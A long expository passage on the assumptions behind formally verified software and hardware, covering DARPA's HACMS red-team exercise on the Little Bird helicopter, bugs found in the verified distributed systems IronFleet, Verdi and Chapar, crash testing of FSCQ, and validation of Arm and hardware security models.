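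The developers review these low-level parts by hand. For the C code, the proof process keeps them from overlooking a function. According to a developers' forum thread, *Which code is verified?*, the prover starts from every entry point of the kernel and follows the calls, and the whole proof fails unless each function it reaches has either a proof or an explicit assumption. No similar check detects hardware facts that are missing from the model.

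### Attacking the Little Bird helicopter

A kernel's proof is useful only if the system built on the kernel is secure too. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, hired professional penetration testers as a Red Team to test such systems in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The main target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The teams first tried their methods on a small quadcopter with a similar design. ARIA, a British research agency, later set up its own red-team track.

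The helicopter has a flight computer, which steers it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2013 the Red Team broke into the original software and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The attack took less than an hour and exploited configuration and memory faults involving third-party components, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

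Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in steps. They first ran the existing software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. Then they split the software into partitions that could communicate only through a few defined channels. Finally, they rewrote the critical partitions in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine, and the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities. seL4's proven isolation was supposed to stop an attacker who controlled that virtual machine from reaching anything else.

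The Red Team had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries, and examined the rebuilt software after each phase of the project. According to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), each phase lasted 18 months, and the attackers came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS. After the first phase, they concentrated on breaking in remotely. Later they also attacked from less critical components on board, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. The developers gave them root access to the camera's Linux virtual machine, which meant full control of it. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

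In February 2017 the helicopter flew autonomously over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, during two attacks. In one, a compromised device was plugged into the USB socket where the aircraft normally stores its flight data. It injected a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA (2025) says two test pilots were on board and that its team was confident enough in the software to risk their lives.

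### What the attacks could show

Klein and colleagues wanted the exercise to confirm the strength of their security claims and to uncover assumptions they had missed. Giving the attackers root access suited both purposes. The isolation theorem assumes that the start-up code sets up the partitions correctly and that no device writes into another partition's memory. An attacker who already controls one partition can try to exploit a violation of either assumption. If the Red Team had needed to break into Linux first, it might have spent most of its time on software that everyone already expected to be weak.

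The flight adds little evidence. DARPA would hardly have put people on board if it had seriously expected the attacks to succeed, so it was nearly certain beforehand that they would fail. The assessments after each phase were more informative, because the attackers could study the source code and look for any attack that worked. One quadcopter demonstration was even weaker evidence than the flight. The verified version resisted the same attacks that had taken complete control of the unverified version, but real attackers would have adapted their methods to the new software.

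It is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the proof, because the engineers introduced partitions, new authentication, a safer programming language and a verified kernel in the same project. An unproven kernel with the same partitions might have survived the same attacks, but the Red Team had no rebuilt helicopter with an unproven kernel to attack. Csmith's testers, by contrast, could compare CompCert with ten unproven compilers.

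An assessor also cannot estimate the system's failure rate from the Red Team's failed attacks the way Bloomfield and Littlewood did from their 4,603 test demands. Those demands were supposed to represent normal operation, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that works. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the attackers' skill, access and time. The Red Team had exceptional access, and a magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says that it had six weeks with the helicopter.

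The security claims did not cover several dangers. The developers assumed the cryptography was sound, and they accepted that an attacker could jam the radio link or use a stolen authorised identity. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, because the aircraft's hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world.

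The camera poses a subtler problem because it is allowed to influence the flight. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point. Isolation cannot stop hijacked camera software from sending false coordinates over a permitted channel. Protection against this depends on the mission manager, the partition that checks the camera's data. It is written in Ivory, which makes crashes and memory errors unlikely but does not prove that the checks are the right ones. Further red-teaming would therefore do better to test the mission manager with plausible but false camera data than to attack the kernel's isolation.

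In its final report, the Red Team called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack", a more modest claim than the "unhackable" of some press coverage. Its finding of no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures applied only to the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase.

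## The 2017 study of verified distributed systems

CompCert and seL4 each run on a single machine. In 2015 and 2016, three research groups published verified distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate over a network and keep working when some of them crash. Fonseca and colleagues then spent more than eight months looking for bugs in all three. They found 16, and every one involved something the proofs assumed.

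### The three systems

Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The servers exchange messages according to a set of rules, called a protocol, that keeps the copies consistent even if some messages arrive late, twice or never. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly because a bug may appear only when a crash coincides with a particular order of messages.

IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, is a library for building replicated services. Its servers use the MultiPaxos protocol to agree on one order for all client requests, and each server then carries them out in that order. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2015) set out in *IronFleet* to raise the standard for distributed systems from "tested" to "correct". They proved both safety and liveness, where liveness means that the system eventually does something useful, such as replying. IronFleet has 34,000 lines of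 code in C# and Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an automated solver for most of the proof work.

Verdi does a similar job with a different protocol, Raft. Its developers wrote and verified it in Coq, which translated the code into OCaml. It has 54,000 lines in the two languages. Verdi is the only one of the three systems that saves data to disk, so a crashed server can recover. Xi Wang, who co-wrote the study, had helped develop Verdi.

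Chapar, from MIT, is a 20,000-line key-value store written in Coq and OCaml. It is designed to provide causal consistency, which is weaker than the guarantees of the other two systems but still rules out seeing an effect without its cause. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who can read the message must also be able to see the photo. Chapar's developers verified two published algorithms for causal consistency and checked small client programs that use the store.

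### Where the bugs were

Fonseca and colleagues read the source code and documentation, listed the assumptions they noticed, and guessed which might be false. They checked these guesses with a fuzzer, debuggers and purpose-built test programs. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs that other researchers had found in unverified systems. Then they reported their findings to the developers.

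| System | Shim bugs | Specification bugs | Tool bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All three | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 |

The study refers to four tool bugs in one passage, but its full list has three. IronFleet, which had no shim bugs, also had the fewest unproven components.

Five of the 11 shim bugs concerned communication, three concerned files on disk, and three concerned limits on memory or message size. Fonseca and colleagues counted nine of the 11 as able to make a server crash or hang.

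### Lost snapshots and lagging servers

Verdi's partial-read bug occurred because the server treated whatever one system call returned as a whole request. The simple fix was to buffer incoming data until the request was complete. The lost-snapshot bug was more serious. A Verdi server logs each event. After every 1,000 events, it saves a snapshot of its whole state and empties the log, so that it never has to replay a very long log after a crash. The shim erased the old snapshot too early, so a badly timed crash lost everything in it.

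Another disk bug was harder to notice. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open its snapshot file, and the shim treated any failure as if no snapshot existed. But opening a file can also fail because too many others are open or because the operating system is briefly short of memory. In one test, the restarted servers answered clients as if they had never received a request, and they gave no error message.

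Three bugs occurred when a server that had been offline needed to catch up. A server that had missed about 200 requests crashed because the update it received was too big for its buffer. At about 2,500 missed requests, the update was too big for a network packet, and the sending server stopped responding to clients. Verdi's developers fixed the first bug and eased the second during the study. Fonseca and colleagues then found the third. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran out of stack memory while building the list of missing entries, and crashed. A recovering server could crash every other server in turn this way.

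Coq had generated the crashing function from proven code. The proof covered which entries the list contained but not how much memory building it took. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the cause lay in the runtime that executes the code. That is reasonable, but it means their finding of no bugs in proven code applies only to the properties the developers had proved. IronFleet's developers, by contrast, had proved that every message fits into a packet, but they had to limit the size of the replicated state to do so.

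### Packets that arrive twice

Chapar's verified algorithms assume a reliable network, but its shim sent updates between servers over UDP, a network protocol that may drop, duplicate or reorder packets. Fonseca and colleagues built a test that exploits this difference. Client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. The network then delivers a second copy of A's first update, and the server applies it again. Client C now reads "Reply" but finds "NA" instead of the request that led to it.

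A lost packet also had lasting effects, because the shim never resent it. Clients of the receiving server never saw the update it carried. They might not see later updates either, because the server held back any that depended on the missing one.

Chapar's developers replied that the store is causally consistent if the communication properties in their model hold, but UDP does not provide those properties. They suggested remedies such as giving up UDP, adding acknowledgements and including reordering in the model.

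The third Chapar bug came from an OCaml library function that the shim called to send messages. The function converts data into bytes and passes them on in pieces through a buffer. If a message was too long for a UDP packet, the function reported an error but left the first part in the buffer, then added the next message to the end of it. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which the combined bytes formed a valid packet containing a request that no client had made, and the receiving server stored it. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour. The researchers reported it to the OCaml developers, who confirmed the problem and began discussing workarounds. Other verified systems use the same library and may have the same fault.

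A client could also cause errors directly by hiding a second "get" command inside the key of the first, because Verdi's shim separated commands with line breaks but did not check whether a key contained one. The server carried out both commands and sent two replies, but the client expected only one. From then on, the client matched each reply to the wrong request, so a request for the first key returned the value of the second.

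### The missing exactly-once guarantee

IronFleet's server filtered out duplicate requests correctly, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification.

To show the consequence, they then combined IronFleet's specification with that of the counter supplied with the library, and proved that a single counter operation could leave the counter in any state. The filter prevented IronFleet's users from seeing this happen, but if a later change had broken the filter, IronFleet's proof would not have detected the error.

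The IronFleet developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. The specification requires linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. The developers understood this to allow a request to take effect more than once, and an application built on the library could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to clarify this.

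Fonseca and colleagues argue that applications generally expect a library of this kind to execute each request exactly once. In their talk on the study, they cite *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015), which describes a mechanism that makes operations linearizable by turning "at least once" execution into "exactly once". That supports their reading of "linearizable". Whichever definition is right, an application developer who reads the term their way will leave out the filter that IronFleet's developers expect the application to have. Fonseca and colleagues suggest preventing this misunderstanding either by adding the exactly-once guarantee to the specification and proving it, or by removing the filter from the server so that nobody relies on it.

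The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example clients, which was meant to check the photo guarantee. After reading the message "Uploaded", the client should have checked that the photo was there. Instead, it checked that the message was not empty, which was always true at that point, so the check would pass whatever the store did. Chapar's developers agreed to correct the bug.

### A build script that took a crash for success

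IronFleet's developers used a build script, NuBuild, to verify and compile each source file. NuBuild started Dafny, which called the lower-level verifier Boogie, which called the solver Z3. NuBuild then searched Dafny's output for two kinds of message: the summary, which gives the number of verified items and the number of errors, and a notice that the prover had died.

When Z3 crashed, Dafny printed both a crash message and a summary. The summary counted only errors that Z3 had found in the program, not the crash. NuBuild checked for the summary first and skipped the other message once it found one. Because the summary listed no errors, NuBuild built the program, even if it contained a plainly false statement.

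Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because of a packaging mistake. The IronFleet distribution included a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not run, yet every program passed. A developer would have seen little sign of the problem, because NuBuild gave no warning, produced an up-to-date program and took about as long as usual. NuBuild could also send work to a cluster, where a machine that ran short of memory might occasionally cause a bad file to pass. The developers accepted a patch that checks for the crash notice first.

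The third tool bug involved the interrupted solver that MIT's lecture notes describe. Boogie did not handle the type of error that an interrupt causes. This mistake was less dangerous because the verifier did not then build the program.

These faults were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend fail-safe verifiers, which report failure unless they have positive evidence of success.

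### How the PK toolkit works

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into PK (Panacea Kit), a set of tools that tests only the parts next to the proven code.

To test Verdi's shim, the researchers wrote three small OCaml programs and linked each one to the shim in place of the proven code. Each program checks one property that the proven code relies on: that messages between servers arrive intact, that messages between clients and servers arrive intact, or that the log is intact after recovery. The oracle is a simple comparison of what the program sent or wrote with what comes back. The programs also use time limits to detect a server that hangs, although neither Verdi's nor Chapar's developers had tried to prove liveness.

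While these programs run, the fuzzer interferes with their packets, disk writes and system calls. It uses a Linux feature that loads a chosen library ahead of the standard one to intercept system calls without changing the program.

A third tool automates negative testing of specifications by making random changes to Dafny source code and rerunning the verifier. It can change part of a condition, block an update to a data structure or remove a statement. The developer chooses which functions to change and how many changes to allow in each. When Fonseca and colleagues tried it on three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that disabled the duplicate filter and still passed verification. The search can take a long time because IronFleet describes its protocol separately from the code that implements it, so the tool has to make matching changes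 to both by chance.

Those averages describe a search for a fault that the testers had already found by reading the code. They knew which functions to choose and what a successful change would look like. A team without that knowledge would have to try many more functions, and would also have to inspect each surviving change to see whether it mattered. (Researchers have since built better tools for mutating specifications.)

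The last part of PK is a set of sanity checks that deliberately make verification fail. If the tools still report success, something is wrong with them. Fonseca and colleagues advise running these checks on the machines that build the software, at the latest when building the production version. Such a check takes almost no effort and would have exposed the NuBuild bug at once.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow in Verdi, the interrupted solver and the useless check in Chapar's client. Fonseca and colleagues explain only the overflow, which depends on memory that the code uses implicitly and that their tests did not track. They suggest monitoring the memory use of proven code and comparing it with the expected use. PK probably misses the interrupted solver because a false program reveals the fault only if someone also interrupts the solver at the right moment. The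 Chapar client is written in Coq, while the mutation tool works on Dafny.

Fonseca and colleagues designed PK after finding these bugs, so its score of 13 out of 16 is not an estimate of how it would do on a new system. The score does show that fairly simple tests can catch most of these bugs. Several came from well-known properties of networks and disks that the developers had overlooked.

### Reducing and tracking assumptions

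Besides testing, Fonseca and colleagues recommend verified libraries for communication between servers, since five of the 11 shim bugs involved such communication, and proofs that cover liveness and resource use. All three systems had custom-built shims. A shared, well-documented shim would receive more testing, and a formal description of what the proven code expects from it would make the tests easier to write. To check a specification, they suggest proving that it implies the expected properties, or verifying an application on top of the system, as they did with the counter. Ideally, someone other than the specification's author would write these checks.

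MIT's lecture notes add that developers should place the boundary between proven and unproven code where the interface is narrow and the assumptions are simple. The notes report that FSCQ, a verified file system, also had shim bugs, such as code that called the wrong proven function.

None of this shows a team which assumptions matter for which result. In *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*, Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026) call assumptions a common cause of unsound verification results and describe a tool they built to show this. Each time the solver proves something, the tool records the facts the solver used and traces them back to lines of the program. It then joins these records into a graph, so a developer can pick a proven property and list everything it depends on, directly or through other methods.

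One of their examples is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The function verifies, but the graph shows that verification depends on a line that assumes n is not negative, written as a comparison between n and a counter just set to zero. This matters because for n = −5 the formula in the specification gives 10, while the function would return 0. The graph also shows that verification does not depend on the stated requirement that n be at most 1,000, so a reviewer can ignore that requirement.

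Brugger and colleagues point out two weaknesses of testing specifications by mutation. It takes a lot of computation, because the verifier has to run again for each of many changed programs. A changed program may also fail to verify only because the change made a proof hint obsolete, rather than because it violated the specification. They instead measure how many statements of a method the proofs depend on. The specification probably does not constrain a statement that no proof uses.

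This takes less work, but it might not have found the gap in IronFleet. IronFleet's proofs require the code to match the protocol description, which included the duplicate filter, so the filter would probably have counted as covered even though the top-level specification did not mention it. A dependency graph also contains only assumptions that appear in the source, so it would omit the belief that one system call returns a whole request if nobody wrote that belief down.

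### Were the protocols really free of bugs?

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the implementation of the protocols themselves and found none. They attribute this to redundancy. A programmer's mistake can cause a failure on its own in ordinary software, but in a proven component it must coincide with a fault in the specification or the verifier that hides it.

Some readers thought this was the more important result. A member of a safety engineers' mailing list had quoted only the passage about the 16 bugs. Faria (2017) replied, in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the quotation might mislead, and he supplied the sentences about protocols. He added that nobody can prove "the 'entire world'", so a wrong assumption will show up sooner or later.

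For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four widely used systems without proofs: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They excluded reports that were unconfirmed, minor or did not affect correct operation. They counted 555 remaining reports, although the categories they list add up to 549. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Storage on individual servers accounted for 230 and management tools for 160.

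They warn against comparing these numbers directly with the 16 bugs they found. The unverified systems are much larger, have many more features and have been used for years. Their bugs came from users' reports, while those in the verified systems came from a few researchers reading code.

A quick calculation supports the warning. Only about 2% of the reports concerned protocols. If each of the 16 bugs had also had a 2% chance of being a protocol bug, the chance of finding none would have been about 70%, so their absence is weak evidence by itself. The eight months of searching are stronger evidence, but Fonseca and colleagues, unlike Csmith's testers, did not search comparable unproven software with the same effort.

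Later tests of unverified systems fill part of this gap. In *Redis-Raft 1b3fbf6*, Kingsbury (2020) tested development builds of a new Raft implementation for the Redis database and found 21 issues. In one, the servers split into groups that overwrote each other's updates. In another, all data disappeared whenever a new server took over. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports violations of Raft's main safety property, that all servers apply the same requests in the same order. Antithesis has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells testing tools, and the builds Kingsbury tested were unfinished. Even so, determined testers find serious faults in unverified implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi's developers proved correct.

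The study shows that shims, specifications and build scripts are a productive place to look for bugs, but not that they are more dangerous than the rest of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that these parts, typically a few hundred lines, deserve special attention, and they contrast them with other trusted parts such as the operating system. But they chose at the start not to look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, and they acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs there.

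The three systems were also research prototypes. Commercial developers would probably have found the partial-read bug within days of putting a server on a busy network. They might not have found the snapshot bug, which appears only after a crash at a particular moment. According to MIT's notes, unverified systems probably have bugs in the corresponding code too, so these faults are not an argument against proof.

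### Verified systems in actual use

In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), Huang, Ebersold and colleagues surveyed 32 verified systems that were in production or available to download, from compilers to air traffic control. They relied on publications, a questionnaire and contact with developers, and did not test the software themselves.

Twenty-two of the teams depended on unverified elements, sometimes deliberately. The developers of HACL*, a cryptographic library, compiled it with GCC instead of the verified compiler CompCert because GCC produces faster programs. Other teams, including those behind the database Ynot and the operating system Verve, left out features to avoid relying on unverified code.

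The clearest parallel to the 2017 study is CoCon, a web-based system for managing academic conferences. Its developers proved that users cannot learn confidential information, such as who reviewed a paper, except as the rules allow. During CoCon's second use, a bug that made privacy violations possible turned up in the web interface, which the proof did not cover.

Members of the same team later built CoSMed, a social media platform with the same design. They argue that its guarantees extend to the whole system because the unproven outer layer essentially passes requests back and forth. The CoCon bug is a good reason to doubt that argument, especially since CoSMed's outer layer also checks who the user is. If that layer confuses two users, the core will show one person's posts to the other even though it works as proven.

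Specifications and tools also caused problems in this group. The developers of Ironclad Apps, a set of secure server programs, asked independent reviewers to read their specifications. The reviewers found three bugs in the specification of memory segmentation and two in the specification of a standard cryptographic function. The developers also encountered a compiler that silently dropped certain method calls. They avoided relying on such tools by verifying the low-level code that the machine runs.

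Proof has also benefited deployed projects. A doctoral student spent two weeks building and analysing a formal model of the emergency software for a Dutch road tunnel that was already open. The student found that the software could get stuck under a rare combination of events, a flaw that the company's unit tests and code review had missed.

Huang and colleagues warn that their sources usually describe successes, so the survey probably understates how often verification projects fail or miss something. They also found it hard to learn what happened to the systems after release. When teams did verify new versions, it took much less time than the first proof. For iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, the first verification run took three hours, while re-verifying after a small change took seconds. But rerunning the proof checks only the proven code. If the web interface or the network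 changes, the team also has to repeat its tests of the shim.

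## Testing models of storage and hardware, 2016 to 2025

Fonseca and colleagues built a fuzzer that injected disk and network faults a proof should allow for, but it could not show whether real devices also do things the proofs rule out. Finding that out requires testing the environment model itself.

### Comparing a model with a real device

Differential testing can check a model by looking for a result on the real device that the model does not allow. A model of a processor's addition instruction allows one result for each pair of numbers, but models of storage usually allow several. CapybaraKV's model assumes that a crash leaves each unfinished chunk either old or new, so a crash with three unfinished chunks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 allowed results. A real drive that left one chunk half old and half new would violate the model.

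It is much less serious if the drive never produces some of the eight results, because a proof that the store loses no data then covers a few cases that never arise. Engineers who are unsure about a device can therefore make the model allow more results, although this usually makes the proof harder.

A mismatch between the model and the device does not show which of them is wrong. If the device works as its makers intended, the team has to correct the model and repeat the proof. If the device is faulty, the team can ask for a repair, or change the model anyway because customers already own the device.

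Operating systems can also differ from a model. Programs call a function named fsync to have a file written to storage. A proof might assume that the data is safe once fsync returns, but Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* that the POSIX standard for operating systems does not require this. On a Mac, a program has to make a different call to be sure. So the same source code could satisfy the assumption on one computer and violate it on another.

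### Crash tests of a verified file system

FSCQ is a file system with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly after a crash. Two research groups tested it along with unverified Linux file systems.

File systems keep recent changes in memory and write them to storage later, or when a program asks. A file system has a crash-consistency bug if a crash can make it lose or damage data it should already have saved. Mohan and colleagues studied 26 such bugs that users had reported in Linux over five years. All of them involved a crash right after a request to save, and 24 took no more than three main operations, such as writing or renaming a file, to trigger on an empty file system.

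These findings made a systematic search practical. One tool, Ace, generates short sequences of operations on a small, new file system, with optional save requests in between. A second tool, CrashMonkey, runs each sequence and records everything the file system sends to storage. It then builds a disk image containing only the writes up to a save request, as if the power had failed at that moment. After the file system recovers from this image, CrashMonkey checks that the saved files are intact. Testers don't have to specify the correct result for each test, because whatever the program saved before the crash must still be there afterwards.

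The tools found 24 of the 26 known bugs and ten new ones in Linux file systems, seven of which had been there since 2014. They also found a bug in FSCQ that lost data.

Kim, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Semantic Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework*, used fuzzing instead. Their tool, Hydra, starts with a disk image and a sequence of system calls, randomly changes one or both, and tracks which code has run to steer later tests towards code that has not. Each test begins with a clean system, so a failure does not depend on the effects of thousands of earlier calls. Developers can plug in different oracles, which are the checks that decide whether a test has found a bug. Kim and colleagues used four, which looked for crash-consistency bugs, departures from POSIX, violations of a file system's own internal checks, and memory errors.

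Hydra found 91 new bugs: 59 memory errors, 23 logic errors and eight crash-consistency bugs in ordinary file systems, and one crash-consistency bug in FSCQ. It also found four departures from POSIX. Hydra exposed a second bug in FSCQ, which Mohan and colleagues had already reported. Kim and colleagues had not expected to find any bugs in a verified file system.

CrashMonkey can miss bugs that take a long sequence of operations to trigger. In one Linux bug, a program shortened a file and saved it, but the file returned to its old length after a crash because the program had just saved a second, unrelated file. Triggering this bug takes five main operations, but Ace, CrashMonkey's test generator, tries at most three. Kim and colleagues estimate that testing sequences of up to five would take more than a week, even on optimistic assumptions. Fuzzing can reach such cases sooner, but it doesn't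 guarantee that every short sequence has been tried.

If FSCQ's proof is sound, the two bugs must come from something the proof assumes. They are most likely in the shim, since MIT's lecture notes report bugs there. Testing a whole file system doesn't show which assumption failed, but the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which one will.

Neither group tested the disk. CrashMonkey creates its crashed disks in software, and Kim and colleagues assume that storage is reliable, so neither campaign would have caught a drive that falsely reported data as safe. The tests therefore provide good evidence about the code around FSCQ's proof, but almost none about the proof's model of the disk.

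### Running Arm's specification as a program

A proof about a compiler or a kernel's machine code needs a model of the processor. Researchers had already tested some of these models. Fox and Myreen compared theirs with three real Arm processors on 281,307 tests. But *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) found no published statement of how anyone had checked CompCert's Arm model. Earlier formal models of Arm processors also left out features that matter greatly to a kernel, such as memory protection and interrupts.

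Reid worked at Arm, where he spent five years on a project to turn the company's official specifications into something a computer could run. The specifications filled more than 6,000 pages and contained over 50,000 lines of pseudocode written for people to read. Correcting syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader. Gaps in the pseudocode were harder to fix. For example, the basic cycle of fetching and carrying out an instruction was described only in English, in passages scattered through the documents.

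Arm already had test suites for its processors, and Reid ran them on the specification. The suite for the 64-bit version of the A-class, the processors that run full operating systems, had over 11,000 programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions. The suite for the simpler M-class microcontrollers had over 3,500 programs and 250 million instructions. The A-class model eventually reached 5,000 instructions per second, so one pass through the larger suite would take a single computer nearly six days.

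The M-class specification passed every test. The A-class specification passed all the tests of ordinary instructions, 99% of the memory tests, and 98% of the tests of switching between 32-bit and 64-bit modes. These figures exclude tests of debugging and multiprocessor features, which made up just under half of the total.

One failed test came from a contradiction between the pseudocode and the English text. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's reference simulator followed the English. Somebody noticed that the test and the simulator disagreed, and changed the test to match the simulator. Reid asked the architects, who said that the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the English, the test and the simulator. Comparing the changed test with the simulator would not have revealed the error, because both had the same wrong answer.

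The work exposed other faults in the test suite. Some tests relied on behaviour that every processor tested so far had shown but that the architecture does not guarantee. Reid also measured which lines of the specification the tests exercised, and found that one floating-point test had inputs that produced +0.0 but none that produced −0.0, which left a branch of the rounding rules untested.

Reid ran random sequences of instructions on both the specification and the simulator, compared the results step by step, and found errors that the hand-written tests had missed. The M-class has separate secure and non-secure copies of some registers, and one error was in the specification of an instruction that reports who may access a memory location.

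Reid also traced how data moved through the M-class specification, to check that non-secure code could never see secure data. Interrupts were a particular concern because the processor delays storing the floating-point registers to save time, so an interrupt handler might be able to read what another program left in them. Reid's tests covered every combination of security modes before and after the interrupt. This kind of analysis found places where the specification did not express what the architects intended, and possible attacks they had not considered.

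Finally, Reid and his colleagues used a model checker to compare the specification with the designs of five processors under development. For a limited number of steps, a model checker can cover all possible inputs instead of a sample. They found bugs in the processors but none in the published part of the specification. They also found that they had misunderstood a rule about instructions for which the architecture allows almost any effect. Ordinary tests had missed this misunderstanding because almost any result would have been correct.

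In *Who guards the guards?*, Reid (2017) reports finding 12 more bugs in the M-class specification, two of them security bugs, by writing a second, higher-level specification and checking the first against it. The second specification consists of general rules, such as one that lists the only ways a processor can leave "lockup", a state it enters after certain serious errors. Tests are poor at checking that something never happens because each test covers only one case.

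An automated solver checked whether each rule could be broken. Reid's *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* reports results for 38 invariants, which must hold before and after every step, and 23 other properties. The solver proved 36 invariants and 21 properties with the security extensions switched off, and 33 and 19 with them on. It ran out of time on most of the others, and Reid warns that if any unproven invariant is false, proofs that depend on it are unsound. He therefore treated the method as a way to find bugs and did not claim that all the rules hold.

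Reid took many of the rules from the English text of Arm's manual, so a mistake that the architects made in both the English and the pseudocode could go undetected. A test oracle taken from a faulty specification adds little to a proof for the same reason.

### Information that leaks through timing

None of these specifications describes how long an instruction takes, but if an encryption program runs slightly longer for some keys than for others, an attacker who times it can learn something about the key. Programmers avoid this by writing "constant-time" code, and they can prove that what an attacker observes does not depend on the key.

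A proof that a program doesn't leak secrets needs a leakage model, which defines what an attacker can observe. A common model includes the branches a program takes and the memory addresses it uses. But modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start running the predicted instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the instructions may already have changed which data is in the cache. An attacker can detect this by timing later memory accesses. A program can therefore satisfy the leakage model on every path it actually takes and still leak a secret through instructions whose results were discarded.

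A speculation contract is a leakage model that also states what a processor may reveal while it works ahead. Let p be a program and x and y two inputs that differ only in secret data. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every such case,

contract(p, x) = contract(p, y) ⟹ hardware(p, x) = hardware(p, y)

A hardware contract lists the observations that a processor may expose to an attacker while running a program. Revizor, a testing tool from 2022, searches for violations of such contracts. It generates short random programs and many inputs, then uses a software model to find inputs with the same permitted observations. It runs the program on the real processor with each of these inputs and measures the cache traces that an attacker could see. If the traces differ, the processor has leaked information that the contract does not allow. On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered known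 leaks of this kind and found new variants.

The tester does not need the processor's design or a list of known attacks. Cache measurements are noisy, though, so a difference counts only if it recurs when the tester repeats the run. Revizor also detects only the leaks that its measurements capture, so a clean result from cache measurements is no evidence about leaks through power consumption.

### Models built from hardware manuals

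Network interfaces, graphics units and other devices on the same chip as the processor can often write to memory directly, so seL4's proof needs an assumption about them. Whether they can do harm depends on hardware firewalls and how software configures them. Manufacturers describe this in manuals of up to several thousand pages and rarely publish the underlying designs.

In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025) wrote formal models of eight hardware platforms based on the platforms' manuals. An engineer translates the relevant pages into a small modelling language, adds a configuration and states a security property, for example that untrusted code can never change a protected region of memory. Where the manual is vague, the engineer can let the model take any possible value. An automated solver then looks for a sequence of steps that violates the property.

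If the solver finds such a sequence, the engineer first checks whether a different configuration would prevent it. If not, the engineer tries the sequence on a real board. On the ThunderX-1, a server chip, the solver found that untrusted code could change the settings that define the protected regions, because the hardware did not check who was making the change. Tests on the chip confirmed this. The current vendor, Marvell, found that the flaw also affected its newer OCTEON processors and issued a fix.

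According to the Raspberry Pi Pico 2's manual, less trusted code could change the security level of the device that copies data around memory, which would have defeated the chip's protection. When Fiedler and colleagues tried this on a real Pico 2, the chip silently ignored the change, so the manual was wrong and the hardware was safe. In all, they found two critical documentation errors, reproduced two known hardware bugs and discovered one new vulnerability.

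They also proved four security properties on three of the platforms. Each proof shows that a condition holds at the start, that every possible step preserves it, and that it implies the security property. With the faster of two solver-based tools, no proof step took more than about 15 seconds. Writing the models, which range from about 1,100 to 9,700 lines, took far longer. The students who wrote many of them found ambiguous manuals a bigger obstacle than the modelling language.

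One of the Pico 2 proofs assumes that only trusted code can change the copying device's security level. The manual contradicts this assumption, and the evidence for it is the test on the real chip. The test therefore supplied one of the proof's assumptions, which is more than looking for a flaw in the proof. But it covered only particular attempts, so untrusted code might still be able to change the level in a way that wasn't tried.

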